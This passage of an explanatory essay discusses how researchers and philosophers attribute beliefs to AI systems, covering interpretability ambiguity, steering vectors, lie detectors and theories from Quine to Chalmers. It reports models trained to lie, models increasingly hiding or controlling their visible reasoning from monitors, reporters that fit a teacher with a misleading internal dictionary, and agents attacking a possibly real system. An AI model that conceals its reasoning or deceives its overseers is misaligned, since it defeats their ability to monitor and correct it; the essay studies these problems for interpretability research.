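*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for multiple explanations in networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can do this in several ways. For example, it could determine whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, or it could determine whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is.

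To test an algorithm, the researchers replaced values inside the network with the values that a different input would have produced. They then checked whether the output changed as it would if the network used that algorithm. Two incompatible algorithms passed this test perfectly in the same network, and each could be located in several places. The researchers also found many circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and several valid interpretations of the neurons in a single circuit. They counted 3,209 valid circuits in part of a network that recognises handwritten digits.

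*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes this ambiguity to two causes. One is *underspecification*, when the measurements fit many explanations, as with the probes that might have learned truth or common belief. The other is *overdetermination*, when a network contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour. Suppose a network stores two copies of its estimate that a bridge is safe, and either is enough to choose a route. Deleting one copy doesn't change the route, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the estimate. Deleting both would show that it does. But a network with only 20 components has over a million combinations of components that a researcher could delete.

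Changing activations can also give ambiguous results. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change a trait such as politeness or truthfulness. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) prove that a vector that makes a model's answers more truthful is not necessarily how the network represents truth.

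A small change v to the activations changes the output by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix describing how each output responds to each activation. If Jw = 0 for some other vector w, then v + w has the same effect as v. For example, suppose the output depends on two activations, a and b, only through 2a + b. Adding 1 to a, adding 2 to b, and adding 3 to a while subtracting 4 from b each raise 2a + b by 2.

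The proof covers only small changes, and only networks in which some w has no effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite evidence that large networks often come close to having such a w. J also varies from prompt to prompt, so a w that has no effect on one prompt might have one on another. They therefore tested five traits in two models. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the average score for a trait by less than 0.2 standard deviations, which they treat as negligible. In a larger test with 50 random vectors, the average change was 0.24 to 0.29 standard deviations for sentiment in both models and politeness in one, which is above that threshold.

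These results show that steering still works after a lot of irrelevant change to the vector. But every modified vector still contained the original one, so they don't show that a truly different vector would work. In a test that comes closer, the researchers extracted vectors for the same trait by two methods and found that they often pointed in very different directions, in one case more than 120 degrees apart. The resulting scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. Such similar scores are surprising if both vectors are effective, but they would also occur if neither had much effect.

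### Do the differences between explanations matter?

The number of equivalent explanations depends on what we want to explain and which explanations we allow. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should state both, along with how they will measure an explanation's errors. They can then reduce underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, and overdetermination by testing more precisely targeted interventions.

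All three changes to the activations are correct answers to the question of what raises the output that depends on 2a + b by 2. To learn how the network distinguishes true sentences from false ones, a researcher can also read the activations. Suppose a is higher for true sentences while b stays the same. Then, of the three vectors, only the one that changes a alone matches what the network does naturally, which neither reading nor steering could show by itself.

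Some differences between explanations don't matter for any question a researcher wants to ask. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They developed a test of whether two networks share an interpretation. The test is based on how similar the networks' activations are, and it doesn't require knowing what the interpretation is.

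They tried it on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four that sort the list and two that count to find duplicates, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high similarity scores. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms. Someone who wants to know whether a network sorts can therefore ignore whether it sorts up or down, just as an observer of two world models can ignore which slot holds the red block.

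The same approach can make questions about belief easier. If a student asks a model about chemistry, it makes little difference whether a probe tracks what the model believes or what the model thinks chemists accept. The difference would matter if the model had discovered something chemists didn't know. To separate the two hypotheses, researchers need cases where they know the model disagrees with the experts. They can create some by giving the model evidence that the experts in a story haven't seen. But they would still be assuming that a probe that passes this test also works on real discoveries, which they can't check in the same way.

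### What written reasoning adds

The most successful detector that Cooney and colleagues tested was a language model that read the other model's written reasoning as well as its answer. It had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only responses in which the reasoning revealed the belief. The score is therefore little evidence of how well the detector would work on a model that leaves the belief out of both its answer and its reasoning.

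Written reasoning is most informative when a model can't solve a problem without it, because the text then has to contain some of the steps that lead to the answer. But the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

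This makes it harder to learn anything from the absence of a suspicious thought. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model secretly believes it is being tested, and then reads a transcript that never mentions this. If a model with that belief would mention it 90% of the time, and one without it never would, the probability that the model has the belief falls to about 9%. If a model with the belief would mention it 30% of the time, the probability falls only to about 41%.

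Even when a model writes down a belief, the text can mislead, as it did when Claude Mythos 5 described the internet as simulated. But the UK institute says that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. Researchers can treat what a model writes as a hypothesis to test, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5's statements.

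## If all evidence leaves a belief open, is there a fact about it?

An observer who has watched an agent, offered it bets, changed its environment and read its activations may still have several hypotheses about what it believes. Perhaps one of them is correct and the evidence can't show which. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. Or perhaps nothing makes one of them more correct than the others, which philosophers call *indeterminacy*.

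Somebody could have counted the people who crossed a certain bridge on a certain day in 1400, but no record survives, so the number is underdetermined. By contrast, there is no fact about whether the air on the bridge today is really 20 degrees or 68, because 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature.

A non-identification theorem doesn't show which kind of case we are in. The wife's bets on her husband's recovery fit both a 10% belief and a 50% belief. To conclude that she has a belief that her bets don't reveal, we have to add that something else about her, such as a state of her brain, makes one of those numbers right. To conclude that there is no fact about her belief, we have to add two other premises:

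- The evidence that the theorem covers includes every fact that could make one hypothesis correct.
- The theorem takes account of every rule about what makes an attribution of belief correct.

The theorem can't supply either premise, and philosophers disagree about both.

### Is there anything beyond behaviour?

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". This could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", since one is never present without the other. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but would first have to translate "the same", and could translate it as "part of the same rabbit". Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals can fit everything the speakers are disposed to say. He thought meaning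 consisted of nothing beyond these dispositions, so there was no fact about which manual was right. The manuals also differ on what the speakers believe.

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that physicists' theories also go beyond their evidence, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about electrons. Quine replied that even if we knew every physical fact, including facts about the speakers' brains, the rival translation manuals would still fit equally well. But the rabbit example concerns only what people say, so it doesn't show that the manuals would still fit equally well once we knew the facts about speakers' brains.

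Donald Davidson, who also started from behaviour, argued in the 1970s that interpreters have to follow a rule of *charity*. They should look for a theory of a speaker that "finds him consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good" (quoted in David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation*, 1974). He reasoned that if we assumed a speaker was wrong about nearly everything, we couldn't tell what their words were about. Charity rules out many interpretations, and Davidson compared the differences between the remaining ones to the differences between temperature scales.

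A crude rule of charity gives the wrong answer about people with misleading evidence. Under that rule, the traveller who keeps setting out after the flood must know that the bridge is gone, and so must love walking. Lewis therefore proposed attributing to people the mistakes we would have made with the same evidence and training. If the traveller hasn't heard about the flood, we would correctly attribute the mistaken belief that the bridge is still there. Lewis's rule is harder to apply to an AI system, whose training is nothing like a human life.

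Under Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, an agent has a belief if we can reliably predict what the agent does by attributing that belief to it. On this view, beliefs are patterns in behaviour, and they are real because an observer who ignored them would need far more information to make the same predictions. The machine described earlier has one fixed rule, which is to take the long road unless someone has tested the bridge and found it sound. Attributing to it a 50% belief that the bridge holds correctly predicts its route before and after the test, but wrongly predicts that it will switch to the bridge if someone charges a toll of 4 on the road. The pattern covers less of the machine's behaviour than of agent A's, so there is a weaker case for saying that the machine has the belief.

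Dennett accepted that two patterns might predict equally well, and that no deeper fact would then favour either. A common objection is that, on his view, too many things would have beliefs. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. We could predict its replies by attributing beliefs to it, but it only looks them up. Dennett could reply that no such machine could fit in the universe, but the example still suggests that whether an agent has beliefs depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. Chalmers (2025) observes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that approaches that use only behaviour have gradually lost favour to ones that use all the physical facts.

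### Do the physical facts settle it?

Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and how he would have behaved in other circumstances. The problem is to work out from these facts what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis asked which physical facts make it true that Karl believes one thing and not another, rather than how anyone could find this out. He assumed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe, so if all the physical facts leave a question about Karl's beliefs open, it has no determinate answer.

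Lewis takes the rules for solving the problem from common sense. Karl's beliefs and desires are whatever system best fits principles such as charity and the principle that he acts for good reasons, which Lewis hoped to spell out as maximising expected utility. Because these principles partly define the word "belief", Lewis holds that a system's fitting them well enough is what makes it true that Karl has those beliefs, not just evidence that he does.

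In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis showed that fitting Karl's evidence and behaviour is not enough. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, gives a numerical example in which three possible worlds are alike in everything Karl will ever observe or do, and differ only in places where he never looks.

| World | First interpretation: probability | First interpretation: value | Second interpretation: probability | Second interpretation: value |
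|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

Under the first interpretation, Karl thinks world 3 is the most likely of the three and likes it best. Under the second, he is certain it isn't the real one and likes it least. But both interpretations give the three worlds a total probability of 0.6 and an average value of 7. Karl's evidence can never rule out one of these worlds without the others, and his actions can't favour one over the others. The two interpretations therefore predict the same behaviour throughout his life.

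Elliott explains why this is compatible with Savage's theorem, which derives a unique probability from preferences. The theorem requires facts about what Karl would choose from any menu of options, whereas Lewis's facts cover only what Karl would do after receiving different evidence. Elliott also denies that choices from imaginary menus would reveal Karl's actual preferences, because changing his options would usually change his beliefs. For example, a traveller who found the long road closed might suspect a flood and trust the bridge less.

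### Can any theory come out true?

Hilary Putnam argued that words have a similar problem. Lewis restates the argument, with a warning that Putnam may have intended something slightly different:

1. An interpretation of our words is correct if it makes the best theory we could ever reach come out true.
2. If that theory is consistent and the world contains enough things, countless interpretations do this.
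3. We can't exclude any of them by adding, for instance, that "bridge" refers to whatever causes us to say "bridge". That only adds a sentence to the theory, and an interpretation can make it true by changing what "causes" means.

Suppose the world contains only a safe bridge and an unsafe tower. Let "the bridge" refer to the tower and "the tower" to the bridge, and let "safe" apply to whatever is unsafe. "The bridge is safe" now means that the tower is unsafe, which is true. Every other sentence built from these words also keeps its truth value.

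Lewis replies that a rule can limit what our words refer to without our having stated it. His rule is that, other things being equal, words refer to more *natural* properties, and beliefs and desires are about them. Natural properties mark objective similarities between things, as having a particular electric charge does. So we should interpret someone as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks.

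Lewis applies the same rule to a puzzle from Saul Kripke. Someone doing arithmetic might intend to add, or to "quadd", which gives the same results as adding for small numbers but gives 5 whenever a number exceeds some limit. Everything the person has said or thought may fit both. Lewis thinks adding is the default interpretation because it is more natural. He allows that people can intend to quadd, but only if they do something that makes adding a worse fit, such as deciding to tease philosophers by quadding from tomorrow.

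Naturalness could also help with the problem that the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour depends on the language we use. Lewis points out that we can reduce any theory to the single axiom "everything is F" by choosing an F that applies to things only in worlds where the theory is true. Allowing only natural properties as basic terms prevents this. This restriction wouldn't exclude Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair, in which the agent has the opposite reward and a planner that minimises it, because the reversed pair can be described using the same properties as the original. Lewis would need charity to exclude it.

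Critics can doubt that properties have an objective ranking of this kind. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* develops a version of Lewis's philosophy, including his account of reference, without perfectly natural properties. Lewis also takes it as obvious that our words have fairly determinate meanings, and infers that some rule must make them so. Quine would have denied that the meanings are determinate. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson dispute the argument, which they associate with Lewis and Davidson, that someone who knew all the physical truths could work out what an agent believes. If physical facts and the rules of interpretation together leave a belief open, either it is indeterminate or it depends on something non-physical.

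### Do preferences show what someone's degrees of belief are?

Representation theorems such as Savage's show that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, an observer can represent the agent as maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that this representation doesn't tell us what the agent's degrees of belief are. Similarly, we can represent a bank machine as a human teller who never tires, even though it isn't human.

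They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and thinks a certain action would endanger her, but he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old beliefs.

The theorem applies to real beliefs only if the numbers it produces are the agent's degrees of belief. Meacham and Weisberg consider treating this further claim as a claim about psychology or as a definition. If it is a psychological claim, the evidence is against it, because people often violate the axioms. For example, many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. If it is true by definition, people who violate the axioms have no degrees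 of belief, and those who obey them maximise expected utility automatically, so it makes no sense to advise them to do so.

Lyle Zynda had already pointed out in 2000 that the same preferences also have representations without probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg's example replaces each probability p with

f = 1/(1 − p) − 2,

and replaces a probability of 1 with infinity. Agent A from the bridge example gives the bridge a 50% chance of holding, so its f is 0 for "the bridge holds", 0 for "the bridge fails" and infinite for "the bridge holds or fails". These numbers don't add up as probabilities must. But suppose an agent with these numbers multiplies each utility by 1 − 1/(f + 2) instead of by f. It values the bridge at 10 × 0.5 = 5, exactly as A does.

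Zynda concluded that only what all these representations share is real. On his view, there is a fact about whether an agent thinks one thing likelier than another, but none about whether its degree of belief is 0.5 or 0. Meacham and Weisberg object that we then can't say that an agent thinks one thing *much* likelier than another, or that one person is more confident than another. They point out that people choose at once between staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 and staking it on George W. Bush being an alien, but take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The difference in belief is much larger in the first choice, which helps to explain why people make it faster.

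A defender of Zynda could recover these sizes from the ranking alone by comparing events with coin tosses, as Savage did. But this works only for agents who definitely rank every event against every series of tosses, and real people may not.

People who think that beliefs are whatever best explains choice can reply that the Holmes story is impossible, because nothing would make Moriarty's beliefs and desires Holmes's own if they had no influence on what Holmes preferred. Lewis could answer differently. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he called his original statement of the problem "unduly individualistic". As Elliott explains, Lewis came to think that what a state represents depends on its typical effects, not on its effects in one individual. Holmes could therefore have Moriarty's beliefs if he were in a brain state that usually leads people to act like Moriarty,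 even though it doesn't affect him that way. What would be typical for a language model is less clear. If developers fine-tune a network to hide something, what is typical for it might depend on whether the original network counts as one of its kind.

The view that beliefs are whatever best explains choice is consistent with the evidence against expected utility. That evidence suggests that a different theory explains choice best, and Meacham and Weisberg name several that predict people's choices better. But a supporter of the view would then have to take people's degrees of belief from the better theory, not from Savage's theorem. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that representation theorems don't show that the probabilities they construct are the agent's degrees of belief.

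### Solving for an AI system's beliefs

Chalmers adapts Lewis's problem to AI. Nobody knows every physical fact about a person, but researchers can know nearly every computational fact about a neural network, including its weights, its activations and what it would do with other inputs. He proposes that they try to build a *thought logger*, a system that takes these facts and lists the network's beliefs, goals and probabilities over time. For a chess program, the log might record a goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then a goal of making that move. Better logs would also give the network's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism that produced it.

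A logger would need a theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Most theories rely on what the state correlates with (*information*), how it affects later processing and behaviour (*use*), or both. These criteria can conflict. If a network stores an accurate estimate of whether a bridge is safe but never uses it, the estimate meets the first criterion but not the second. Two researchers who apply different criteria could therefore write different logs, even if both know every number in the network.

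Chalmers describes a language model that researchers edited to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". It had some of the dispositions of something that believes the tower is in Rome and lacked others. We could measure these dispositions in more detail, but that might not settle whether the model has the belief, because our concept of belief doesn't specify how many of them are required.

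Chalmers expects researchers to develop more precise concepts for such cases. He thinks "belief" has several meanings, and that disputes about which is the real one are partly about words. He also suggests broader notions of goals and representations that don't require a mind, so even a thermostat can have them. Meacham and Weisberg's complaint about definitions applies here too, since a newly defined state might have little to do with what we wanted to know. Chalmers answers that the new concepts must help explain and predict what systems do. He expects AI systems to follow at least a version of the principle that agents act in ways they believe will achieve their goals.

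Some of the relevant facts may also lie outside the network. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that its rivers contain a different liquid that looks and behaves like water. People there who say "water" mean that liquid. Two networks with identical weights, trained on identical text from the two planets, could have beliefs about different liquids. No measurement inside either network would reveal the difference, but a researcher who knew where each came from could tell them apart. Chalmers suggests that for most purposes researchers could write "the clear liquid around here" in the log.

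### When an honest reporter chooses its own dictionary

A practical version of Putnam's problem arises when developers train a reporter to answer questions about a predictor's internal state. Even if they could guarantee that the reporter never misreported what it found in the predictor, it would still need a mapping from our words to the predictor's internal states, and training would reward any mapping that made the teacher's answers true.

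In the vault example, the reporter could connect "the diamond is in the room" to the predictor's representation of a diamond on the camera's screen. When the thief puts up a picture of the diamond, the reporter answers that the diamond is in the room, which is true under its own dictionary. This reporter gives the same answer as the human simulator, but it doesn't have to predict what a person would conclude.

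A more extreme reporter could predict the teacher's answers and then construct a dictionary that makes them true. Logicians have proved that any consistent set of sentences in a standard formal language is true under some interpretation. A particular network might not have enough distinct parts to supply such an interpretation, and developers could penalise dictionaries that are long or that change from one question to the next. But if the teacher makes mistakes, the intended dictionary will make some of the teacher's answers false, and a scrambled dictionary may fit those answers better.

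There may still be a fact about what the predictor believes. But even if Lewis is right that naturalness helps determine what the predictor's states represent, training doesn't reward the reporter for choosing the most natural interpretation, so the reporter could learn a different interpretation from the correct one.

One possible remedy is to train the reporter on explanations by interpretability researchers, who examine both how the predictor works and whether the answers are true. They could also record when each representation first appears during the predictor's training and what it responds to. The reporter would learn any systematic mistakes these researchers make, but training would at least reward it for using the predictor's structure.

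### What would count as success?

The positions set different standards for someone who claims to have learned a model's beliefs.

| Position | What counts as success | What to say about a remaining tie |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs are hidden facts | Finding the state that is the belief, even if rival hypotheses predict equally well | At most one answer is right |
| Quine | A translation that fits everything the model is disposed to say | No fact favours either |
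| Davidson | An interpretation that makes the model mostly consistent and right | The difference is like one between temperature scales |
| Lewis | The interpretation that best combines fit, charity and naturalness | Indeterminate between the best ones |
| Putnam's premises | Any interpretation that makes the best theory true | Almost everything ties |
| Dennett | A pattern of beliefs and goals that predicts new behaviour | No deeper fact favours either |
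| Zynda | The order in which the model ranks possibilities by likelihood | Different numbers with the same order are only notation |
| Meacham and Weisberg | A degree of belief that belongs to a well-tested psychological theory | More evidence about psychology might break it |
| Chalmers | A log of attitudes that explains what the model does | Often a choice between concepts of belief |

The choice between these standards doesn't matter for some purposes. Dekel and Lipman (2010), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, describe the goals of economic theory as prediction and understanding, and someone who only wants to predict a model's decisions can use any of the tied interpretations. But before concluding from a tie that there is no fact about the belief, an observer should check whether the interpretations would still make the same predictions after an intervention that nobody has tried.

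The two agents discussed earlier attack a computer system that might be real, one mainly because it is mistaken and the other mainly because it is reckless. They behave like each other both before and after learning for certain that the system is real. But they would behave differently if someone instead convinced them that there was a 30% chance it was real. The first, which considers the harm five times the benefit of finishing the task, would stop, since 0.3 × 5 is more than 1. The second, which considers the harm only 1.5 times the benefit, would go ahead, since 0.3 × 1.5 is less than 1. Even on Dennett's view there is a fact about which agent we have, because the two patterns predict different behaviour.
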